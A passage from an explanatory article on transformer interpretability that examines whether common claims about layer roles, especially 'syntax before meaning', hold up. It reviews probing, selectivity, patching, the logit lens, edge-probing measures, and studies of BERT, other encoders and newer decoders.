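# Do common claims about what transformer layers do hold up in new models?

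## What does it mean to say that a transformer layer has a role?

Almost all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, one after another. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, Llama 3.3 70B has 80 and GPT-3 has 96. Interpretability, the field that studies how such models work internally, has produced several rules of thumb about these layers. The usual account is that early layers handle grammar, late layers handle meaning, facts are stored somewhere in the middle, and the deepest layers do so little that some can be removed. Researchers rely on these rules when they choose which layers to read, edit or remove. Many of the rules come from work on BERT and GPT-2, released in 2018 and 2019. Whether they hold in newer models depends partly on the models and partly on what it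 means for a layer to "handle" something.

### From a sentence to a prediction

GPT, Llama and Qwen models are decoders, which means that they predict each token from the tokens before it. (BERT is an encoder and uses the words on both sides.) When a decoder is given the text "The capital of France is", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, here roughly one per word. A lookup table called the embedding matrix then supplies a vector for each token. In the largest GPT-2, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. At this point, the vector for "is" contains nothing about France.

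Each layer then applies attention and an MLP, or feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head at the position of "is" computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at every position up to its own, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It averages the value vectors at those positions using these weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the vector for "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "France" moves information about France to the position where the model makes its prediction. A layer has many such heads working in parallel. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands each token's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function, projects the result back down and adds it to the token's vector.

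Both parts add to the vector, and neither replaces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a normalization step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the token vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ for the embeddings. Substituting each layer into the next gives

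$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

The vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the model has learned the relevant fact, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

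### Why the architecture gives no layer a job

Layers 5 and 50 follow these same equations and have the same size. They differ only in their parameter values, which are learned in training. Training rewards good next-token predictions, regardless of how the layers divide the work. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, accordingly describes the familiar hierarchy as one that researchers hypothesize develops during training.

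The architecture imposes an order on computation, because a layer can only use what earlier layers have written. A computation with two dependent steps therefore needs two layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from toy models with only attention and at most two layers. Given the text A B C A B, a two-layer model can continue with C. A head in the first layer writes information about the previous token onto each position, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, a head in the next layer uses that information to find C and copy it. The paper calls this second head an induction head, and such heads appeared only in models with at least two layers. Connected components that carry out an identifiable computation in this way form a circuit. The first head must be in an earlier layer than the second,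 but training determines whether they are in layers 2 and 3 of a forty-layer model or in layers 20 and 31.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers usually use when training transformers, gives one reason to expect no sharp division of labor between layers. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist points out that it penalizes many small changes less than one big one. Training should therefore tend to spread a computation over as many layers as possible. This argument is plausible but is not a measurement. If it is right, claims of the form "layer 12 does X" will often be too specific to be true.

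The residual stream adds a further complication because, according to Elhage and colleagues, information a layer writes to it persists until another layer actively deletes it. Layer 30 can therefore read directly what layer 3 wrote, and multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives the strength of that connection. But the stream has limited room. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by writing the negative of what they read. How long information lasts is therefore an empirical question. If layer 2 identifies "capital" as a noun in a particular sentence, that information may well still be in the vector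 at layer 20, even though layer 20 did not compute it.

### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. For example, if a linear probe can tell nouns from verbs using only the activations at layer 6, then part of speech is readable at layer 6.

High accuracy can mislead, since a probe may simply memorize which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the same probe to predict these tags. Since the tags mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorizing. The measure they proposed is

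$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their test model was ELMo, a language model from before the spread of transformers, with two layers that take context into account. A linear probe using vectors from the first of these layers scored 97.2 percent on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second was much better at memorizing random ones.

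More importantly for claims about layers, selectivity can reverse a ranking. On part of speech, ELMo's first layer scores higher than its second by accuracy (97.2 to 96.6), but the second scores higher by selectivity (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover close to the input, and that probes there rely on it. The reversal does not hold for every task. On grammatical links between words, their simplest probe showed hardly any difference in selectivity between the layers (6.7 against 6.2). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task in which "love" must always carry the same tag looks little like natural language and is relatively trivial. This objection is a good reason to treat selectivity as a check on a probe, but it does not justify going back to raw accuracy.

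*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) computed selectivity at each layer of 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes could recover a word's base form ("walk" from "walked") from early layers with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, yet selectivity stayed close to zero at every depth. This is partly a result of the method, because finding a base form is nearly the same as looking up the word, which is what the control task measures. Still, someone who saw only the accuracy curve would have credited the early layers with more linguistic knowledge than the evidence supports.

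Probes leave the model alone. Two other tools interfere with it, and both measure an effect of the form

$$\text{effect} = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{altered run})$$

where $M$ is some score of the output, such as the logit for "Paris". In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average value: delete what layer 12 adds, and see how far the score for "Paris" falls. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on a different text. For example, one can copy the vector for "France" at layer 12 into a run on "The capital of Italy is" and see whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. If it does, the vector carried information that the rest of the model uses. It does not follow that layer 12 produced the information, because the vector contains everything that layers 1 to 12 have written. To test layer 12's own contribution one has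 to patch only what that layer adds, and reports of patching results do not always keep the two apart in their conclusions.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, multiplies a middle layer's vector by the output matrix, as if the model stopped there, to see which next token scores highest. Given "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token in the middle of GPT-2 was "oreceptor", and it became "oregressive" only in later layers. The post acknowledges that the lens can miss information the model holds. In a passage that repeats the word "plasma", the lens showed the right continuation only in the very last layers, although the model must have kept some record of the word all along in order to copy it. The lens also works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that on one passage in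 GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while a version with a learned translation step for each layer produced sensible guesses earlier. Someone using only the logit lens could easily have concluded that predictions in that model begin to form at layer 21.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Layer 12 does X" can mean that X is readable at layer 12, that the model computes X there, or that the output depends on layer 12 for X.

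Readability is the weakest of these claims and the easiest to establish, since a probe with a decent control is enough. It doesn't imply that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Showing that a model computes X at layer 12 requires comparing the residual stream before and after the layer, or examining what the layer itself writes. If a linear probe for X fails after layer 11 and succeeds after layer 12, then layer 12 either computed X or rearranged information that was already present in a form the probe could not use. Whether rearranging counts as computing is partly a matter of taste, but a paper should state which of the two it found.

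Testing whether a model depends on a layer requires intervening on that layer, and the result can mislead in both directions. If ablating layer 2 destroys the model's grammar, it may also have destroyed its arithmetic and spelling, because every later layer relies on input of a certain kind. Layer 2 is then necessary for grammar without being specific to grammar. A harmless ablation may only mean that other components do the same work. Such redundancy is common. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behavior it belongs to, which leaves 20 to 40 percent for the rest of the network.

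### The generalizations, and how one of them travels

The rules of thumb about layers can be summarized as seven generalizations. "Role" does not mean the same thing in all of them, which is partly why evidence for one gives little support to the others. In the table, relative depth is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers in the model, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 40 of 80 have the same relative depth.

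| Generalization | As people usually state it | Sense of "role" most at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax before meaning | Early layers handle grammar, late layers handle meaning | Readable, often taken as computed |
| Facts in the middle | Middle layers, especially their MLPs, store factual knowledge | Computed; output depends |
| Reasoning late | Multi-step inference happens in the late layers | Computed |
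| Deep layers removable | One can cut many of the deeper layers at little cost | Output depends |
| Same stages in all models | Every model goes through the same phases at similar relative depths | All three |
| Middle layers shared and most informative | Middle layers use a language-neutral code and give the best features | Readable |
| Circuits at fixed depth | A given circuit sits at the same relative depth in different models | Computed |

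The claim that syntax comes before meaning still circulates as a settled matter. In March 2026 Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026), proposed a way to combine the vectors from all layers of a model into a single representation for tasks such as sentiment classification. They tested it on 13 decoders from the Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their related-work section presents it as something research "has revealed" that lower layers capture surface and lexical features, middle layers syntax, and upper layers semantic abstraction. The two papers they cite for this date from 2019 and studied BERT, an encoder. (Whether BERT itself bears the rule out is a question of its own.)

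Experiments by Ulanovski and colleagues neither support nor refute the rule. When they labeled each layer's vector with its depth, accuracy on Pythia 410M fell in most cases. An attribution method applied to Gemma 2 2B gave the layers roughly equal credit. They conclude that knowing which layer a vector came from doesn't help in combining the layers. But the vectors may already contain information about their depth, and tasks like recognizing what a bank customer wants do not separate grammar from meaning, so a hierarchy could exist without showing up in these results.

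The rule can affect where researchers choose to measure activations. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) cites one of the same 2019 studies as having confirmed that BERT is "a carefully constructed linguistic pipeline", though any such pipeline would have been learned in training rather than constructed. The paper measures activations at layer 8 because the model supposedly shifts from processing structure to processing meaning there.

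Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web tool in which one AI model explains the internals of another, OLMo 2 7B, to non-specialists. The explaining model also checks claims such as "Early layers handle syntax", their own example, under some hard-coded rules. If that claim appeared often in the model's training text, the model may rate it plausible for that reason alone. In their worked example, "The capital of France is", they describe a progression from basic grammar to geographical knowledge. But the early-layer features they list include one for "country-related information" alongside one for the use of articles. The same data would support about as well the claim that OLMo processes meaning from the early layers onward.

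The rule has lasted partly because the literature behind it is lopsided. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on what transformers learn about syntax. BERT and its variants supplied 58 percent of the results, and only 19 percent of the studies intervened on the model. Most of the evidence is therefore about what researchers can read out of BERT-like encoders, while the models people now want to understand are mostly decoders.

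### Four verdicts

A generalization about layers applies to some set of models, its reference class, even when nobody names it. "Early layers handle syntax" might be about BERT, all decoders, or every transformer anyone will ever train. When researchers test a claim on newer models in its reference class, it can hold as usually stated, hold in a weaker form (for instance, as an average tendency with exceptions, or only in some model families), or fail because a suitable test contradicts it. If nobody has run the relevant experiment on those models, the claim is untested, and it counts as neither failed nor confirmed, however often people have repeated it.

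Whether a claim holds up also depends on what "role" means. One example is the claim that the middle layers of a modern decoder handle tense and other inflections. For English, Li and Subramani found that linear probes could identify inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 throughout the network, with selectivity clearly above zero. The claim is therefore true if it means that inflection is readable in the middle layers, though it is just as readable in the layers before and after. If the claim means that the middle layers compute inflection, it looks wrong, at least for most of the work, because inflection is already readable near the input. Whether the model's predictions depend on the inflection information in those layers remains open. Li and Subramani added vectors to shift a word from past tense toward the "-ing" form, which usually changed their own probe's classification,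 but they did not check whether the model then predicted different words.

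## Did BERT really process syntax before meaning?

The claim that language models process syntax before meaning comes mainly from three papers published in 2018 and 2019. All three relied on probes, so they measured where information can be read from a model. Even by that weak standard, their results separate syntax from meaning much less cleanly than the claim suggests.

### The first evidence

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, studied language models of three designs: a four-layer recurrent network of the same kind as ELMo, a six-layer transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network. They tested every layer in three ways. One linear probe predicted each word's part of speech, and another predicted a phrase's type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, from the vectors at its two ends. The third test, which needed no training, used 904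 sentences containing a pronoun. They picked the earlier noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's and checked whether the pronoun referred to it.

Part of speech was easiest to read from layer 1 of the recurrent network, layer 2 of the transformer and layer 3 of the convolutional network. Phrase structure was easiest to read from the same layer or a higher one. In the pronoun test, layers near the top of each model identified the right noun most often, 52 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the best simple rule tested.

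Peters and colleagues described this as local syntax in the lower layers and longer-range semantics in the upper ones. But their evidence for the semantics was the pronoun test, and a pronoun is often far from its noun. They themselves explain the order of the tasks by how much context each requires. An order from nearby to distant context therefore describes their results at least as well as an order from syntax to meaning.

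The differences between layers could also be small. In *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced ELMo, the first layer was only half a percentage point more accurate than the second for parts of speech, while word senses were easier to identify from the second. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores later cast doubt on even the first layer's small lead.

The version of the rule people now quote most comes from Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* They concluded that the 12-layer BERT-base has surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their main evidence was ten classification tasks on whole sentences. For each layer, a probe received the vector of the special token that starts the input, which serves as a summary of the sentence.

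| Category | What the probe had to detect | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word the sentence contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 7 |
| Syntactic | Two neighboring words swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Subject singular or plural | 6 |
| Semantic | Object singular or plural | 7 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
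| Semantic | Two joined clauses swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | A noun or verb replaced at random | 12 |

The surface tasks do peak in different layers from the others, but the syntactic and semantic tasks mostly share the same layers, and only one semantic task peaks in the top layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, calls the conclusion surprising for this reason. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* cites these results to justify choosing layer 8, and it assigns abstract semantic features to layers 10 to 12. However, four of the five semantic tasks peak below layer 10, and none of the ten tasks peaks at layer 8.

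Reporting a single best layer can also suggest more precision than the scores allow. The probe for tense scored 82.2 percent at layer 1 and between 89.5 and 90.0 percent from layer 6 to layer 12, so its peak at layer 9 is very weak evidence of where BERT acquired the information. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, proposed measuring where information emerges instead of where a probe scores highest.

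### How edge probing turns scores into a depth

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compares BERT to the fixed sequence of steps in older language software. That software tagged the parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found the names, worked out who did what to whom, and then linked pronouns to nouns.

Their method, edge probing, puts all of these tasks into one format, in which a probe predicts a label for one or two stretches of a sentence. In "The nurse thanked the driver", for example, it might receive "thanked" and "the nurse" and have to predict that the nurse is doing the thanking. The probe receives only the vectors of the tokens inside those stretches, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from context that BERT has already mixed into them. BERT's weights stay fixed throughout.

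Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks. Three covered grammar: parts of speech, constituents (phrases) and dependencies (grammatical links between words). The others covered named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant acted deliberately) and relations between nouns.

They summarized each task with two numbers. For the center of gravity, one probe reads all layers at once, as a weighted sum of their vectors. Training sets the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which add up to one, along with the rest of the probe. The center of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

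$$\text{center of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

Layer 0 is the embedding layer and $L$ is the last layer. A high value is supposed to mean that the useful information is in the higher layers.

The expected layer uses a series of probes. The first reads only layer 0, the next reads layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole model. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the amount by which the score rises when the probe gets access to that layer, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

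$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

The sum starts at layer 1, so it excludes cases that the probe can solve from the embeddings alone. It also excludes cases that the probe never solves.

### The order in BERT, and its exceptions

Tenney and colleagues report that both measures gave the same order in the 24-layer BERT-large: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles, then coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order at roughly the same relative depths.

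"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" describes its analysis as exploratory. It examines one encoder, BERT, and says further work is needed to determine whether the trend holds more generally. It also notes that finding a pattern with a probe does not tell us how the model uses it.

Another limit is that semantic information was generally spread across the whole network, whereas syntactic information tended to concentrate in a few layers. For proto-roles and relations, the mixing weights were close to uniform and the score rose gradually across nearly all layers. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents semantic information poorly or whether such information is inherently harder to localize. Either way, "semantics sits in the upper layers" is a poor description of these results.

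The two measures also differ on which layers matter most. Gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to the fact that a probe can guess many cases from shallow statistics. Even at layer 0, the probe got 89 percent of the part-of-speech tags right. The expected layer therefore depends heavily on how many easy cases a task contains.

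Single sentences did not always follow the average order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base first labeled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organization (the sports team) after identifying the word's semantic role as the thing "he" had smoked. In a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", they first labeled "today" as an ordinary noun and a date, but the labels in later layers fit the reading of "china today" as a television network. In both cases a more basic label changed as higher-level information became available, which a strict pipeline would not allow. Tenney and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, so these examples don't show how often such changes happen.

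### Spread can look like depth

Take two invented tasks and a model with three layers. The scores are those of the cumulative probes.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Gains at layers 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.10, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Task B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.06, 0.04, 0.04 |

The expected layers are

$$A: \frac{1(0.10) + 2(0.02) + 3(0.01)}{0.13} \approx 1.31, \qquad B: \frac{1(0.06) + 2(0.04) + 3(0.04)}{0.14} \approx 1.86$$

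Both tasks gain most at layer 1. B gets the higher number because its remaining gains are spread more evenly, and no later layer resolves B in particular. Seen alone, the two numbers make it look as if the model handles A before B.

The effect grows with the number of layers in the model. If a task gained the same amount at each of BERT-large's 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5. It would look far deeper than a task that gains mostly in layers 1 to 7, even though every layer would matter to it equally. This should most affect the semantic tasks with near-uniform profiles.

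Spread affects the center of gravity differently. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a center of gravity of 12, which falls within layers 9 to 20, where the concentrated tasks have their weights, so an evenly spread task need not look deep. If the semantic tasks really depended on higher layers, both measures should be high for them. If they are only more spread out, the expected layer should still be high, but the center of gravity may not be.

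### The reappraisal

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked this by correlating each measure with the order of the eight tasks in the pipeline. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer and 0.319 for the center of gravity, which is not statistically significant with eight tasks (p = 0.44). The unevenness of a task's gains across layers had a correlation of −0.869, nearly as strong as the expected layer's, so more semantic tasks tended to have more evenly spread gains. The largest gain came at layer 1 in six of the tasks and by layer 4 in the other two.

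Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all. Layer numbers are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but nothing guarantees that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 20 to 21. They call what Tenney and colleagues computed "more of a layer torque". This objection seems less serious than the one about spread, because an average of ordinal numbers can still be a useful rough summary. Niu and colleagues' alternative, which uses only the ranking of the gains within each task, still correlates with the pipeline order (−0.793, where the pipeline predicts a negative sign). But it changes the order of some tasks. Coreference, which is supposed to come late, ends up slightly shallower than phrases. On all eight tasks, gains tended to shrink with depth.

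They applied Kendall's tau to the results of Jawahar and colleagues. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They ranked surface tasks first, syntactic tasks second and semantic tasks third, and compared this ranking with each task's best layer. Tau was 0.596, but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The table above shows why. Of the 15 possible pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in only eight, earlier in three and at the same layer in four.

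The task labels are also debatable. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and the number of the subject or object are arguably grammatical. Relabeling them as syntactic would strengthen the case for the rule, since the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12. But two tasks are little evidence for a rule, and one of them shares its best layer with the task of detecting swapped words.

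To avoid relying only on published scores, Niu and colleagues built a new probe, GridLoc, and ran it on BERT-base with the same ten tasks. GridLoc computes separate weights for each sentence, over token positions as well as layers, whereas Tenney and colleagues had learned one set of layer weights per task. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training for each, which gave 600 data points per task. Tau was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

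The preferred layer also varied widely between sentences. Its standard deviation exceeded one layer on six of the ten tasks and reached 2.4 layers for tense. When detecting swapped words, changing only the random seed reduced the standard deviation from 2.16 to 0.78 and removed a cluster of sentences for which layer 12 got the most weight. Researchers who train a probe only once could mistake variation caused by the seed for a property of BERT.

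Token positions were much more stable. For tense, GridLoc put most of its weight on the verb at every layer, and for subject number, on the subject. Tree depth was the exception, with prepositions getting the most attention at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3. Both are parts of speech, so information from a single level of the supposed pipeline was spread over different layers.

These results do not refute the pipeline, partly because researchers dispute how well attention weights show what matters in a network. Niu and colleagues call the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive. They point out that the data are equally consistent with all the layers carrying surface, syntactic and semantic information side by side, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

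### Other encoders, languages and labels

If the order came from language itself, other encoders should show it at similar depths. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, XLNet learns to predict words in shuffled orders, and ELECTRA learns to detect which words another model has replaced.

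They first found that mixing weights can be misleading when layers' vectors differ in length. A layer contributes its weight times its vector to the sum, so a layer with short vectors needs a large weight to contribute much. XLNet's embedding vectors are far shorter than those of its later layers, so a large weight on them may only compensate for their length. This casts doubt on Toshniwal and colleagues' (2020) conclusion that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference. BERT's vectors vary much less in length, so the problem is smaller there.

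Fayyaz and colleagues probed each layer separately and measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with a probe on that layer. Higher compression means the labels are easier to extract. The researchers then computed a center of gravity from the compression values and found that linguistic information came earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA.

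The differences in these centers are modest. Calculated from the published values, the centers for semantic roles are about 6.0 in XLNet, 6.3 in BERT and 6.4 in ELECTRA. For coreference they are 6.1, 6.5 and 6.8. An even spread over layers 0 to 12 would give 6, and all the centers stay close to that because every layer has substantial compression. The best layers differ more. Semantic roles peak at layer 4 in XLNet and layer 7 in both BERT and ELECTRA. Named entities peak at layer 4 in XLNet, layer 9 in BERT and layer 6 in ELECTRA, so ELECTRA is not later on every task by this measure. Part of its later center comes from its top layers, which keep more of the information than BERT's do.

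These results also conflict with the syntax-before-meaning order within BERT. Semantic roles peak at layer 7, one layer before syntactic dependencies, though the scores at neighboring layers are so close that the order may mean little. Coreference peaks at layer 9.

Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that the models differ because of their training objectives. BERT and XLNet have to recover words at the output, so their last layers may discard some abstract information, while detecting replaced words requires context right up to the output. This is plausible, but XLNet also differs from BERT in architecture, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and training objective.

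The order reported for English also held approximately in Dutch. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) used edge probing on Dutch text and found it in both BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and multilingual BERT, which was trained on 104 languages. Multilingual BERT's mixing weights always peaked earlier, though. For most tasks, the most useful layers were between 5 and 9.

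Part-of-speech tagging showed a less orderly pattern. For 85 percent of words, the probes on every layer of both models gave the right answer. Among the harder words, performance on pronouns, conjunctions and other closed classes rose over about six layers and then mostly held steady. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers, while performance on verbs improved over more layers than performance on nouns. In BERTje, the probes tagged the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and correctly in all other layers. De Vries and colleagues recommend combining layers rather than picking the best one.

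Even the choice of linguistic theory can change the layers in which a probe locates a task. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) probed multilingual BERT for semantic roles under several annotation schemes. PropBank numbers a verb's participants and stays close to syntax. VerbNet uses general roles such as Agent and Instrument, and FrameNet uses roles specific to a situation, such as Buyer and Seller. The English sentences were the same under all three.

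Under every scheme, the probes for participants drew on the same layers as the dependency probe. For the verb, the English PropBank probe also drew on those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes put more weight on lower layers, which hold information about word identity. The schemes with more meaning in their labels thus relied on lower layers, the reverse of what the syntax-before-meaning rule predicts. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's explanation is that these schemes group verbs by sense, which lower layers already encode to some extent. German PropBank gave results like FrameNet's, which fits the fact that its annotators had converted it from FrameNet-style labels.

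However, a probe for whether one sentence follows from another worked better on deeper layers. So some kinds of meaning become readable late in BERT, while verb sense is at least partly available early.

### What held up in BERT

Surface information, such as sentence length and word identity, is easiest to read in BERT's lower layers. This is the best-supported part of the rule, though people mention it least, and it holds up under the statistical tests and GridLoc.

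The evidence also reasonably supports a progression from local to wider context. Jawahar and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict if a hidden verb should be singular or plural. With no misleading noun between subject and verb (such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table"), the probe scored 90.9 percent at layer 1 and 95.7 at its best layer. With four such nouns, it scored 20 percent at layer 1 and 48.9 at layer 9. The task is grammatical throughout, and only the difficulty and the distance change. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that small units such as subjects and objects have lower expected layers than the structure of the whole sentence, in both BERT-base and BERT-large. This finding is subject to the weakness of the expected layer as a measure, but it agrees with the other evidence.

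A boundary between syntactic and semantic layers has much weaker support. Parts of speech tend to become readable in earlier layers of BERT than coreference, but the two also differ in how much context they need, and most of the other tasks overlap. The claim that syntax comes before meaning therefore holds only in a weaker form for what is readable in BERT, and these studies don't test what BERT computes first.

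The popular claim that "early layers handle grammar" also leaves out the stage before syntax. This makes it questionable even for BERT, the model that made it famous, before anyone applies it to a decoder. *A Primer in BERTology* reports a wide consensus that syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. It also reports that the depth of words in the syntax tree is easiest to recover from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base. Graichen and colleagues likewise summarize earlier reviews as placing much of the syntactic information in the middle layers.

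## Do today's language models process syntax before meaning?

Newer language models are mostly decoders, and one early study of a decoder seemed to agree with the work on BERT. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had people label the text patterns that activate individual units in a decoder's MLPs. Simple patterns dominated the lower layers, and semantic ones were more common in the upper layers. Researchers have since looked for grammar and meaning in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-V3, but they disagree about whether grammar comes before meaning, largely because they measured different things.

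### Early evidence from a decoder

Geva and colleagues treat an MLP as a kind of memory. Leaving out bias terms, they write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector, each row of $K$ is a key, and the corresponding row of $V$ is a value. A unit is active when $x$ matches its key ($f$ sets negative matches to zero), and the MLP sums the values, each weighted by how active its unit is. Each unit therefore pairs a pattern in the text with a vector that the MLP adds to its output when that pattern occurs.

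The researchers studied a model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 16 layers of 4,096 units each. They picked ten units per layer at random. For each unit, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most, and a graduate student in language processing looked for patterns shared by at least three of them. The student marked each pattern as shallow, such as a recurring phrase, or semantic, such as a recurring topic. One unit in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16.

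As a check, Geva and colleagues deleted single words from the texts that most strongly activated each of 1,600 units. Deleting the last word affected the activation of units in the upper layers less than in the lower layers, so upper-layer units depend less on the exact wording at the end of the text.

This evidence has an advantage over a probe because it shows what a layer's own units respond to, not everything the residual stream contains. But the labels had no category for syntax, and a unit can fire on the word "substitutes" without using grammar. The result therefore supports an order from surface form to topic, similar to the best-supported part of the rule in BERT. It also comes from 160 units in one model, with one person judging each unit, so the boundary at layer 10 is a rough estimate.

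### Sentences that share a structure or a meaning

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, a much larger and newer decoder with 671 billion parameters. For each of about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, they had a chatbot write a "syntax twin", a sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. The twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also collected paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the structure. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care".

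If a layer represents structure, two sentences that are close together there should have twins that are also close together. For each original sentence, Acevedo and colleagues found its nearest neighbor among the other originals. They then ranked how near the twins of those two sentences were to each other, compared with all the other twins, and repeated the procedure in the opposite direction. With $N$ sentences and an average rank of $\bar r$, their measure amounts to

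$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{2\bar r}{N}$$

The similarity is close to 1 if the nearest neighbors always match and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. A similarity of 0.7 among 2,000 sentences corresponds to an average rank of about 300, which is far from both random and a perfect match.

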